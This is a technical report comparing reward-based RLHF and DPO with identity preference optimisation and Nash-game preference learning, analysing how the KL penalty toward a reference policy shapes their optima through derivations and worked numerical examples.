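# KL regularisation and identity preference optimisation between reward-based and game-based learning from human feedback

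## Preference data, reference policies and the KL penalty

Learning from human feedback means training a language model on people's judgements of its output. People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, so developers usually show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a numerical reward to these comparisons and then train the model to maximise it. In a newer approach, they treat the comparison as a game and look for a model that no rival beats. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which directly maximises the chance of winning a comparison, shares features with both approaches. These methods usually include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and much of their mathematics concerns the effect of that penalty.

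### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A language model samples a response y to a prompt x, so theorists describe the model as a policy π, where π(y|x) is the probability of y given x. They treat the whole response as a single choice, although the model generates it one token at a time.

Before using any comparisons, a developer usually trains the model on a large body of text and then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of this fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The responses that raters compare come from a sampling distribution, μ. In the standard pipeline described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the fine-tuned model generates the pairs, so μ and π_ref are the same. They differ when a developer reuses a public dataset or collects answers from another model, which is why *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*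 (Chen, He et al., 2026) defines them separately. The sampling distribution may also change during training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) distinguishes offline training, where μ stays fixed, from online training, where the current policy can supply new responses.

Raters disagree, so each comparison has a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability p(y ≻ y') as the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y'. The dataset doesn't record this probability, only single verdicts, each of which favours y with probability p(y ≻ y'). The only constraint on general preferences is that p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) add up to 1.

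An example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows how much freedom that leaves. Suppose the prompt is "Why are there tides?" and there are three responses: A is short, B is technical and C uses an analogy. There are three equally common kinds of rater. The first ranks the responses C, A, B; the second B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Each rater is consistent. The following table gives the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the row response to the column response.

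| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The population prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, even though no member has cyclic preferences.

Averaging a row over μ gives p(y ≻ μ), the chance that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. If μ is uniform, all three responses score 1/2. If μ gives A probability 1/2 and B and C probability 1/4 each, A still scores 1/2, but B falls to 11/24 and C rises to 13/24. C gains because it usually beats A, which has become more common.

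### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on a reward, a developer needs to get from comparisons to a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry (BT) model, which *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It gives each response a scalar reward r and sets

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

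Chess ratings work in much the same way. The developer fits r by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

Under the model, the log-odds of a comparison, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two rewards. These differences add up along a chain of comparisons. Munos and colleagues give a table of preferences that fits the model exactly, with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9. The second response beats the first at odds of 2 to 1 and the third beats the second at 9 to 2, so the third must beat the first at 9 to 1.

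Around a closed loop the differences must cancel. For any rewards whatever,

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

In the tides example, each of the three log-odds is log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. No choice of rewards can produce that sum, because rewards make the log-odds around a cycle sum to zero. The same is true of every preference cycle, since all its log-odds are positive.

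A developer can still fit the BT model to such data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate p(y ≻ μ), though not the separate pairwise probabilities. The three responses therefore get equal rewards under uniform sampling. If A appears half the time and the raters' preferences stay the same, the fit puts C about 0.17 above A and B about 0.17 below it.

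It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add that fitted BT models predict only about 70% of verdicts. This is weak evidence of cycles, because disagreement among raters also limits accuracy. When raters split two to one, no model can predict more than two thirds of verdicts, even if there are no cycles. Their direct comparison of a BT reward model with a model that reads both responses together is more useful. They trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. On reasoning questions, the pairwise model picked the better response 94.8% of the time and the BT model 87.8%, while on ordinary chat the two were about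 level. This is a good reason to consider pairwise models, but it doesn't show that preferences are cyclic, since right answers to reasoning problems presumably beat wrong ones in a consistent order.

### Measuring and penalising departure from the reference

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

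If the reference gives two responses probability 1/2 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368, with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the policy matched the reference, and log 2, or 0.693, if the policy always gave the first response. Reversing the arguments changes the value, since KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.511 here. If the policy puts any probability on a response that the reference never gives, KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite, so a policy under this penalty can only reweight responses that the reference could already give.

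The standard reward objective, averaged over prompts, is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π and the coefficient τ > 0 sets the price of departure. A larger τ holds the policy closer.

Developers use the KL penalty mainly because they do not trust the reward model on every response. The model has learned from responses drawn from μ, and Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as keeping the policy near the distribution on which the model is accurate. Developers also want to preserve variety, since a policy that simply maximises reward can collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model does not remove the accuracy problem. Ye and colleagues describe preference models as only locally accurate, and add that human raters make mistakes and may not represent the wider population.

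The KL penalty is a crude safeguard against errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a policy kept close to the reference is still maximising a flawed reward. The paper also cites successful training runs for mathematical and other reasoning that omit the penalty. At least one of those runs used rule-based rewards. A rule that checks answers does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference, but a reward learned from comparisons can.

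### The closed-form solution

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

The constant Z only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

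r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

Put this in place of r(y) in the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_r(y)) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. (This follows from log t ≤ t − 1: the sum Σ_y π(y) log(π_r(y)/π(y)) is at most Σ_y [π_r(y) − π(y)], which is at most zero.) So the unique maximiser is π = π_r, or

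π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

The argument does not require r to be a reward. Azar and colleagues prove the result for an arbitrary function of the response, so r can be a preference probability such as p(y ≻ μ). The last form of J shows that using a policy π instead of the optimal π_r lowers J by exactly τ KL(π‖π_r).

In the two-response example, let the first response have reward 1 and the second reward 0. The policy (0.9, 0.1) is optimal when exp(1/τ) = 9, or τ ≈ 0.455. Its objective value is 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.368 ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy and about 0.68 for always giving the first response. As τ grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference. As τ falls towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference can produce.

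When r lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) stays between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ), as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. This is because exp(r/τ) and its average, Z, both lie between 1 and exp(1/τ). At τ = 1, no response becomes more than 2.72 times as likely as it was under π_ref. At τ = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which barely constrains the policy.

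### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π_r is hard to use because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. RLHF developers have therefore typically used reinforcement learning to approach the optimum, sampling responses from the model as it trains. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids both computing the sum and sampling from the model during training.

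They start from the rearranged formula, r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x). The BT model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels:

p(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − τ log[π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)]).

The preference probability now depends on the policy alone, so a developer can fit the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost, the DPO loss is

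L(π) = −E[log σ(τ log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − τ log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])],

averaged over the dataset. At the start of training π equals π_ref, both log-ratios are zero and every pair contributes log 2. Each step then raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

DPO keeps the BT model but changes the computation. Azar and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the best-fitting BT reward, even where the BT model is false, provided a finite best-fitting reward exists. None exists if one of two responses always wins, because its fitted reward grows without bound. On the tides table with uniform sampling, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so DPO's optimum is the reference policy.

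### Games, best responses and equilibria

The alternative to a reward is to ask which policy wins. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. The two players' scores always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. The best response to a player who always plays rock is paper, but always playing paper loses to scissors, which in turn loses to rock. If both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, every move scores 1/2 on average and neither player can gain by changing strategy. A pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, as these are, is called a Nash equilibrium.

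Munos and colleagues set up the same kind of game between language models. Each player chooses a policy, both policies answer the prompt, and a player's score is the probability that a rater prefers its response. The tides table is rock-paper-scissors with less decisive wins, and in equilibrium each player again gives each response a third of the time. If the opponent answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, as in the earlier example, the best policy is to answer C every time, which wins with probability 13/24.

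An equilibrium policy in this game wins at least half the time against any opponent, because it scores exactly 1/2 against itself and the opponent cannot lower that score by switching to another policy. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. When preferences form a cycle, each response loses to another, so the equilibrium policy has to randomise among several. As in reward-based learning, researchers usually add a KL penalty towards π_ref, here for both players.

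### Notation for the penalty

Notation for the strength of the penalty varies between papers, and a larger value of the same letter can mean a stronger penalty in one paper and a weaker one in another. Here τ always multiplies the KL divergence.

| Source | Penalty as written | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues; Munos and colleagues; Calandriello and colleagues | τ KL | none |
| Rafailov and colleagues | β KL | τ = β |
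| Ye and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | (1/η) KL | τ = 1/η |
| Chen and colleagues | (1/β) KL | τ = 1/β |

A large η therefore means a weak penalty. For example, η = 10 corresponds to τ = 0.1. Munos and colleagues use τ as this report does, but they write μ for the reference policy and η for a learning rate, so those two symbols need translating in their formulas.

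## Whether to maximise log-odds or preference probabilities

Under the BT model, maximising reward means maximising the average log-odds of winning a comparison. A developer could instead maximise the probability of winning. The two goals agree for a single comparison, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does, but they differ once a developer averages over many comparisons and weighs the result against a KL penalty. Azar and colleagues compare the two by writing both as cases of a single objective they call ΨPO.

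### The ΨPO objective

Take any non-decreasing function Ψ of the preference probability. For a single prompt, the objective is

maximise E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π and y' from the sampling distribution μ. Since μ is fixed, each response has a fixed score,

g(y) = Σ_y' μ(y') Ψ(p(y ≻ y')),

and the objective is the average of g under π, minus the penalty. This has the same form as the reward objective, with g in place of the reward, so the closed-form solution carries over:

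π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so the score is p(y ≻ μ), and one can think of IPO as ordinary RLHF with this probability as the reward. The main alternative is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)).

Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. Under the identity function, the first improvement adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.41. Azar and colleagues consider the log-odds weighting potentially undesirable because it heavily rewards a policy for making near-certain wins slightly more certain.

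### Log-odds and the BT model

If the BT model holds, the log-odds version of ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The proof is short. The log-odds are then r(y) − r(y'), so the score is

g(y) = r(y) − Σ_y' μ(y') r(y').

The last term is the same for every y, so it multiplies every unnormalised probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This leaves π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), which is the optimum of both RLHF and DPO and does not depend on the sampling distribution.

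At least one way of constructing comparisons guarantees that the BT model holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which one generator supplies all the winners and another independently supplies all the losers. Such data always fit the model, and a response's reward is the log of its probability under the first generator divided by its probability under the second. Synthetic comparisons that pair a strong model's responses as winners with a weak model's as losers are close to this case.

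When the BT model fails, RLHF with the best-fitting reward and DPO still share an optimum, provided that reward is finite, but the log-odds version of ΨPO generally has a different one. This version averages the true log-odds, whereas RLHF and DPO replace them with the nearest set that a reward can produce. As Pukdee and colleagues explain, BT fitting finds that set by minimising the KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the fitted ones, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. So DPO is a special case of ΨPO only under the BT model.

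A bigger network doesn't remove this error. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it by adding up the log-odds around a triple of responses, squaring the sum and averaging over random triples. The result is zero exactly when the BT model holds. For the tides table with uniform sampling, it is about 0.96. The paper proves an upper bound on DPO's excess loss with one term for the limits of the network and another for this failure of the model. Only the first term can shrink as the network grows. If the log-odds and fitted scores are bounded, the excess loss is also at least a positive constant times this measure.

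This can happen even when preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two thirds of the time. The order is consistent, but under the BT model the first two results imply that A beats C at odds of 4 to 1, when the actual odds are 2 to 1.

Even where the BT model is exactly right, maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different policies, so the BT assumption doesn't settle which objective to choose. Munos and colleagues show this with their three responses, which have rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9. Without constraints, both objectives favour the third response. If the policy has to give the first response twice the probability of the third, however, mixing the two in that ratio earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 from always giving the middle response, but the middle response wins 50 of every 99 comparisons with the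 mixture. The mixture has the higher average because it occasionally earns a high reward, which is of little use to someone who only wants to win most comparisons. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can impose a similar constraint in a soft form.

### Preferences at or near certainty

Suppose there are two responses and raters always prefer the first. The fitted reward gap then grows without bound, and the closed-form solution gives the second response probability zero in the limit, however common that response was under the reference policy. Raising the KL penalty τ doesn't prevent this, because an infinite gap divided by a large number is still infinite.

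Under IPO, the penalty keeps working. With μ uniform over the two responses, the winner's score is the average of 1/2 (against itself) and 1 (against the loser), or 3/4. The loser scores 1/4. If the reference policy is uniform too, the winner gets probability

σ(1/(2τ)),

which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

If raters really are unanimous, the developer may want to drop the losing response. The more serious problem is that small samples are often unanimous when the population isn't. Suppose raters prefer the first response 80% of the time and the developer collects three verdicts. All three favour the first response with probability 0.8³, or 51%. When they do, the estimated preference probability is 1, and the log-odds optimum computed from the data excludes the second response, although a fifth of raters prefer it. With a single verdict per pair, the estimate is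 always 0 or 1, and in this example it favours the wrong response a fifth of the time.

Real datasets look more like the single-verdict case. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect each pair to have one or at most a few annotations, and policies to have billions of parameters. They analyse an idealised dataset in which every response appears in exactly one pair and the policy can adjust each response separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the losers' probabilities go to zero, for any τ > 0. The loss barely restricts where the freed probability goes, so some near-optimal policies give almost nothing to the winners in the data and nearly everything to responses that no rater has seen. In their account, the penalty can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change the limit.

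Mathematical reasoning is a practical case of effectively certain preferences, because raters or checkers compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that DPO can be particularly harmful here because correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens. Pushing an incorrect solution towards zero probability can also lower the probability of the steps it shares with correct ones.

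Standard RLHF uses the same BT likelihood, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because developers regularise the separate reward model, which leaves it underfitted and keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. Suppose training stops when the gap between two rewards is 4, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 98%. With a uniform reference policy, the loser keeps 1.8% of the probability at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 4, so raising τ again keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early can supply some of it.

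This explanation is plausible, and Fisch and colleagues provide some support for it. They fit an explicit reward model and then train the policy so that its log-ratios match the differences in reward. The method performs about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased data and better than both DPO and IPO on biased data, particularly when they use several reward models to guard against errors. A bounded objective such as IPO's limits how far a misleading dataset can move the policy, but it cannot detect that the dataset is misleading.

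Sampling error also affects IPO. In the example with three unanimous verdicts, at τ = 1, IPO would give the winner a probability of 0.57 using the true preference probability of 0.8, but gives it 0.62 using the estimate of 1. At τ = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.953 and 0.993, so the loser gets about a seventh of the probability it should. Unlike when maximising log-odds, a larger τ reduces the effect of this error under IPO, as Azar and colleagues also found in small sampled experiments.

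### Equal τ, unequal strength

The two-response case also shows why a developer can't carry a value of τ from one method to the other. Let the first response win with probability p, and let μ and π_ref be uniform. Under the log-odds objective, the odds of giving the first response rather than the second are

(p/(1 − p))^(1/τ).

Under IPO, the two scores differ by p − ½, so the odds are

exp((p − ½)/τ).

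At τ = 1, the log-odds policy gives each response as often as it wins. With p = 0.8, the winner's probability is 0.80 under log-odds and 0.57 under IPO. The table gives this probability for several values of p.

| Preference probability p | Log-odds, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
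| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Close to p = ½, log-odds grow four times as fast as the probability, so IPO with a quarter of the penalty gives almost the same result for near-even preferences. The match gets worse as preferences become more certain. IPO needs τ ≈ 0.22 to give the winner a probability of 0.80 when p = 0.8, and τ ≈ 0.11 to give it 0.99 when p = 0.99, so no single conversion factor works for every pair. An experiment that runs DPO and IPO at the same τ therefore compares a policy held weakly to the reference with one held strongly to it, which may explain part of any difference in their results.

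### The same ranking with a different spread

Even with more than two responses, DPO and IPO rank the same response highest despite their different choices of Ψ, as long as the reward is unrestricted and finite and the data consist of pairs drawn independently from μ. This follows from the condition that the best-fitting BT reward must satisfy.

The fit chooses r to maximise the expected log-likelihood,

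Σ_y Σ_y' μ(y) μ(y') p(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')).

Take the derivative with respect to the reward of one response, z. Up to a constant factor, it is

μ(z) Σ_y' μ(y') [p(z ≻ y') − σ(r(z) − r(y'))].

At the optimum this is zero, so for every z that μ can produce,

p(z ≻ μ) = Σ_y' μ(y') σ(r(z) − r(y')).

This is the result of Munos and colleagues that the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate. With the fitted rewards of the opponents held fixed, the right-hand side is a function of r(z) alone. Each term increases with r(z), and the function is the same for every response, so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher p(y ≻ μ).

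The optimal DPO policy multiplies π_ref(y) by an increasing function of r(y), and the optimal IPO policy multiplies it by an increasing function of p(y ≻ μ). Ranking responses by π(y)/π_ref(y) therefore gives the same order under both. Ranking them by π(y) alone can give a different order, because each policy reweights π_ref. If π_ref gives one response 90% and a slightly better one 10%, a strong KL penalty will leave the first response more likely under either method.

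Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the ranking result for uniform sampling and connect it to a voting rule, the Borda count, which scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Their proof also covers fitting with a squared penalty on the rewards, which keeps them finite even when some preferences are certain. Their main worry is that the rule ignores how much each preference matters to a user, because a comparison records only which answer the user preferred. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which is a small gain for the majority and a large loss for the students who need the money. Switching to IPO would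 not help, since with uniform sampling its score is the Borda count.

The ranking result depends on the policy being free to adjust each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example where it isn't. Three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has only one parameter, and raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. The data contain 50 comparisons of the first response with the third and five of each other pair. Both methods learn mostly that the first response beats the third, and by raising the probability of the first they make the second, which is the best, the least likely. The average reward falls from 1 under the uniform starting policy to 0.90 with DPO and 0.97 with IPO. With ten comparisons of each pair, both methods improve on the starting policy, reaching 1.17 and 1.03. A language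 model has far more parameters, but its responses also share them, so the ranking result is an idealisation for real models.

### A four-response test

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and IPO with the following preferences. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y1** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
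| **y2** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **y3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **y4** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them three times in four. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, IPO picks y4 and DPO picks y1. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 in the first row, which they say skews the preference heavily towards y1.

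If sampling is uniform, the first-order condition contradicts this. The average win rates are 0.4975 for y1, 0.3775 for y2, 0.4375 for y3 and 0.6875 for y4, so y4 must also have the highest BT reward. The results below come from solving the condition numerically and applying the closed-form solutions at τ = 0.1.

| Response | p(y ≻ μ) | IPO probability | Fitted BT reward, relative to y4 | DPO probability |
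|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.4975 | 0.12 | −0.85 | 0.0002 |
| y2 | 0.3775 | 0.04 | −1.37 | below 0.0001 |
| y3 | 0.4375 | 0.06 | −1.11 | below 0.0001 |
| y4 | 0.6875 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.9998 |

DPO's optimum favours y4 even more strongly than IPO's. The reported result may come from the particular comparisons in the experiment. For example, if a dataset compared y1 with y2 far more often than any other pair, the BT fit would put y1 first. But those pairs would not be drawn independently from a uniform μ, and the result would not show that DPO and IPO rank responses differently in general.

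The explanation about the 0.99 fits the log-odds version of ΨPO better, though 0.99 is slightly too small even there. The average log-odds are 0.60 for y1 and 0.82 for y4. If the 0.99 were raised above about 0.996, and the reverse probability lowered to match, y1 would have the highest average. DPO would still choose y4, because y1's average win rate can't exceed 0.5 however likely it is to beat y2. DPO and log-odds ΨPO can therefore choose different responses when the BT model fails.

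DPO and IPO also share a weakness in this table, as both rank y3 above y2 although y2 beats y3 three times in four. Wills and colleagues propose a measure that detects this, called contextual preference accuracy. It is the share of comparisons in which the probability ratio of the preferred response to the other is higher under the policy than under π_ref. Since the measure depends only on the ranking relative to π_ref, the DPO and IPO optima always get the same score. On this table, with every pair of different responses equally common, they score 62%. Swapping y2 and y3 in the ranking would raise that to 71%.

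### How far a bounded score can move the policy

Because p(y ≻ μ) lies between 0 and 1, the bound noted by Wu and colleagues applies to the IPO optimum, so π(y)/π_ref(y) stays between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ). Every response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a nonzero probability.

The upper limit is tighter when the reference policy also supplies the comparisons (μ = π_ref). The average of p(y ≻ μ) over μ is then exactly ½, because any policy wins half its comparisons with itself. By Jensen's inequality, the normalising constant Z is at least exp(1/(2τ)), so no response can become more than exp(1/(2τ)) times as likely as it was under π_ref. At τ = 0.1 that limit is 148, compared with 22,000 from the general bound.

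The general bound also covers a BT reward, but only if that reward is bounded. Wu and colleagues assume that it lies between 0 and 1, so under the BT model no response beats another more than σ(1), or about 73%, of the time. This rules out the near-certain preferences that cause the problem. IPO doesn't need this assumption about the raters.

A bounded score also limits how much estimation error can change the optimal policy. If every estimate of p(y ≻ μ) is within ε of the truth, each response's probability under the IPO optimum is within a factor of exp(2ε/τ) of its correct value. The score and the normalising constant each contribute half of the exponent. With errors of up to 0.05, the factor is 1.1 at τ = 1 and 2.7 at τ = 0.1. Log-odds have no comparable guarantee, since an error of 0.05 can move an estimated preference probability from 0.95 to 1, where the log-odds are infinite.

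## Whether to compete against fixed data or against the policy itself

IPO scores a response by its chance of beating an opponent drawn from μ, so the optimal policy depends on which responses the developer collected. If μ contains many weak answers, a policy can score well by beating those and still lose to a stronger opponent. Munos and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing μ with another policy trained for the same goal.

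### The regularised preference game

Write p(π ≻ π') for the chance that a response from π beats one from π'. In the regularised preference game of Munos and colleagues, a player who chooses π against an opponent's π' receives

p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref).

Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy and collects what the other pays. The last term makes the two payoffs add up to 1, but it doesn't affect the player's choice, because the player can't change π'. Against a fixed opponent, the player therefore faces the penalised problem from the first section, with p(y ≻ π') as the reward. The best response is

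π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ).

If the opponent is μ, this is the IPO optimum. IPO thus computes one player's best response to an opponent that never replies. At an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, that policy must be the best response to itself:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*)/τ).

This π* is the regularised Nash policy. It appears on both sides of the equation, so in general there is no closed-form solution and developers need an iterative algorithm to find it. The equation no longer contains the sampling distribution μ, so with the true preference probabilities, π* would be the same whatever the dataset. In practice μ still matters, because learned preference models are accurate only near their training data.

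Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, identify π* as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes choose the worse ones, and each player's choice probabilities take account of the other's. In the most common version, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by a constant. The regularised Nash policy has this form, with τ as the constant and π_ref as a starting weight on each response. The randomness here comes from the penalty, whereas economists usually attribute it to human error.

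### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

The payoff is concave in a player's own policy and convex in the opponent's, because the preference term is linear in each policy and the KL divergence is convex. The minimax theorem for such games therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

The rest follows from a fact in the first section: against a fixed opponent, any policy π scores exactly τ KL(π‖b) less than the best response b. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are best responses to each other. Against π₂, replacing π₁ with π₂ costs τ KL(π₂‖π₁), so

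p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) − ½ + τ KL(π₂‖π_ref) = τ KL(π₂‖π₁).

Against π₁, replacing π₂ with π₁ gives the same equation with the labels swapped. When the two are added, the penalties cancel and the preference probabilities sum to 1, which leaves

0 = τ KL(π₂‖π₁) + τ KL(π₁‖π₂).

Both divergences must be zero, so the players use the same policy. Suppose two such policies exist, each the best response to itself. Adding the loss from switching from the first to the second to the loss from switching back gives the same equation, so these policies must also be identical. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with a related argument that uses a general condition for concave games.

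The argument relies only on τ > 0 and p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, so it still holds when preferences are cyclic. Without the penalty, there can be several equilibria. For example, if raters are indifferent between two responses that both beat everything else, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

### Two payoffs and two opponents

A developer can choose the opponent separately from the function Ψ discussed in the previous section. Combining the two opponents with two payoffs, log-odds and the identity, gives four objectives.

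| Payoff | Fixed opponent μ | The policy itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds** | Log-odds ΨPO; the RLHF policy under BT | Log-odds game; the RLHF policy under BT |
| **Preference probability** | IPO | Regularised Nash policy |

Under the BT model, the choice of opponent makes no difference in the first row. The log-odds of y beating y' are r(y) − r(y'), so the payoff in the log-odds game is

[E r(y) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)] − [E r(y') − τ KL(π'‖π_ref)],

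with y from π and y' from π'. As Ye and colleagues point out, the game separates into two reward problems. Each player maximises the first bracket without regard to the opponent, and the solution is the RLHF policy.

The preference probability doesn't separate like this, because the logistic function is not linear. The two policies in the second row therefore generally differ from the RLHF policy at the same τ, even when the BT model is exactly right. For the three responses with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9, with uniform μ and π_ref and τ = 0.1, RLHF gives the best response with probability above 0.999999, IPO with probability 0.936 and the regularised Nash policy with probability 0.944. Most of the gap between RLHF and the other two comes from the payoff, and changing the opponent has little effect.

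When preferences form a cycle, the two games in the right-hand column also differ from each other. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium weight on each response in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two. With preference probabilities, the margins above ½ are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so a, b and c get weights of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36. With log-odds, they get 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38.

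Both unpenalised games exclude every response outside the Smith set, which is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If an equilibrium policy sometimes gave a response outside this set, a rival could copy the policy but replace those responses with suitable ones from inside the set. The rival would then win on average under either payoff, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy. The two games can still exclude different responses within the set. For example, a response that beats a single opponent 99% of the time may be included under log-odds but not under preference probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the same property for games with a general payoff Ψ(p) and gives a condition on Ψ that ensures it. One of its test cases has two three-way cycles, with every member of the first beating every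 member of the second, so the equilibrium should mix only responses from the first cycle.

### When the opponent matters

With only two responses, IPO and the regularised Nash policy are identical. Let the first beat the second with probability p, and let an opponent ν give them with probabilities ν₁ and ν₂. The difference between their scores is

[½ν₁ + pν₂] − [(1 − p)ν₁ + ½ν₂] = (p − ½)(ν₁ + ν₂) = p − ½.

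The opponent cancels, so this holds for any μ, and an example needs at least three responses to show a difference.

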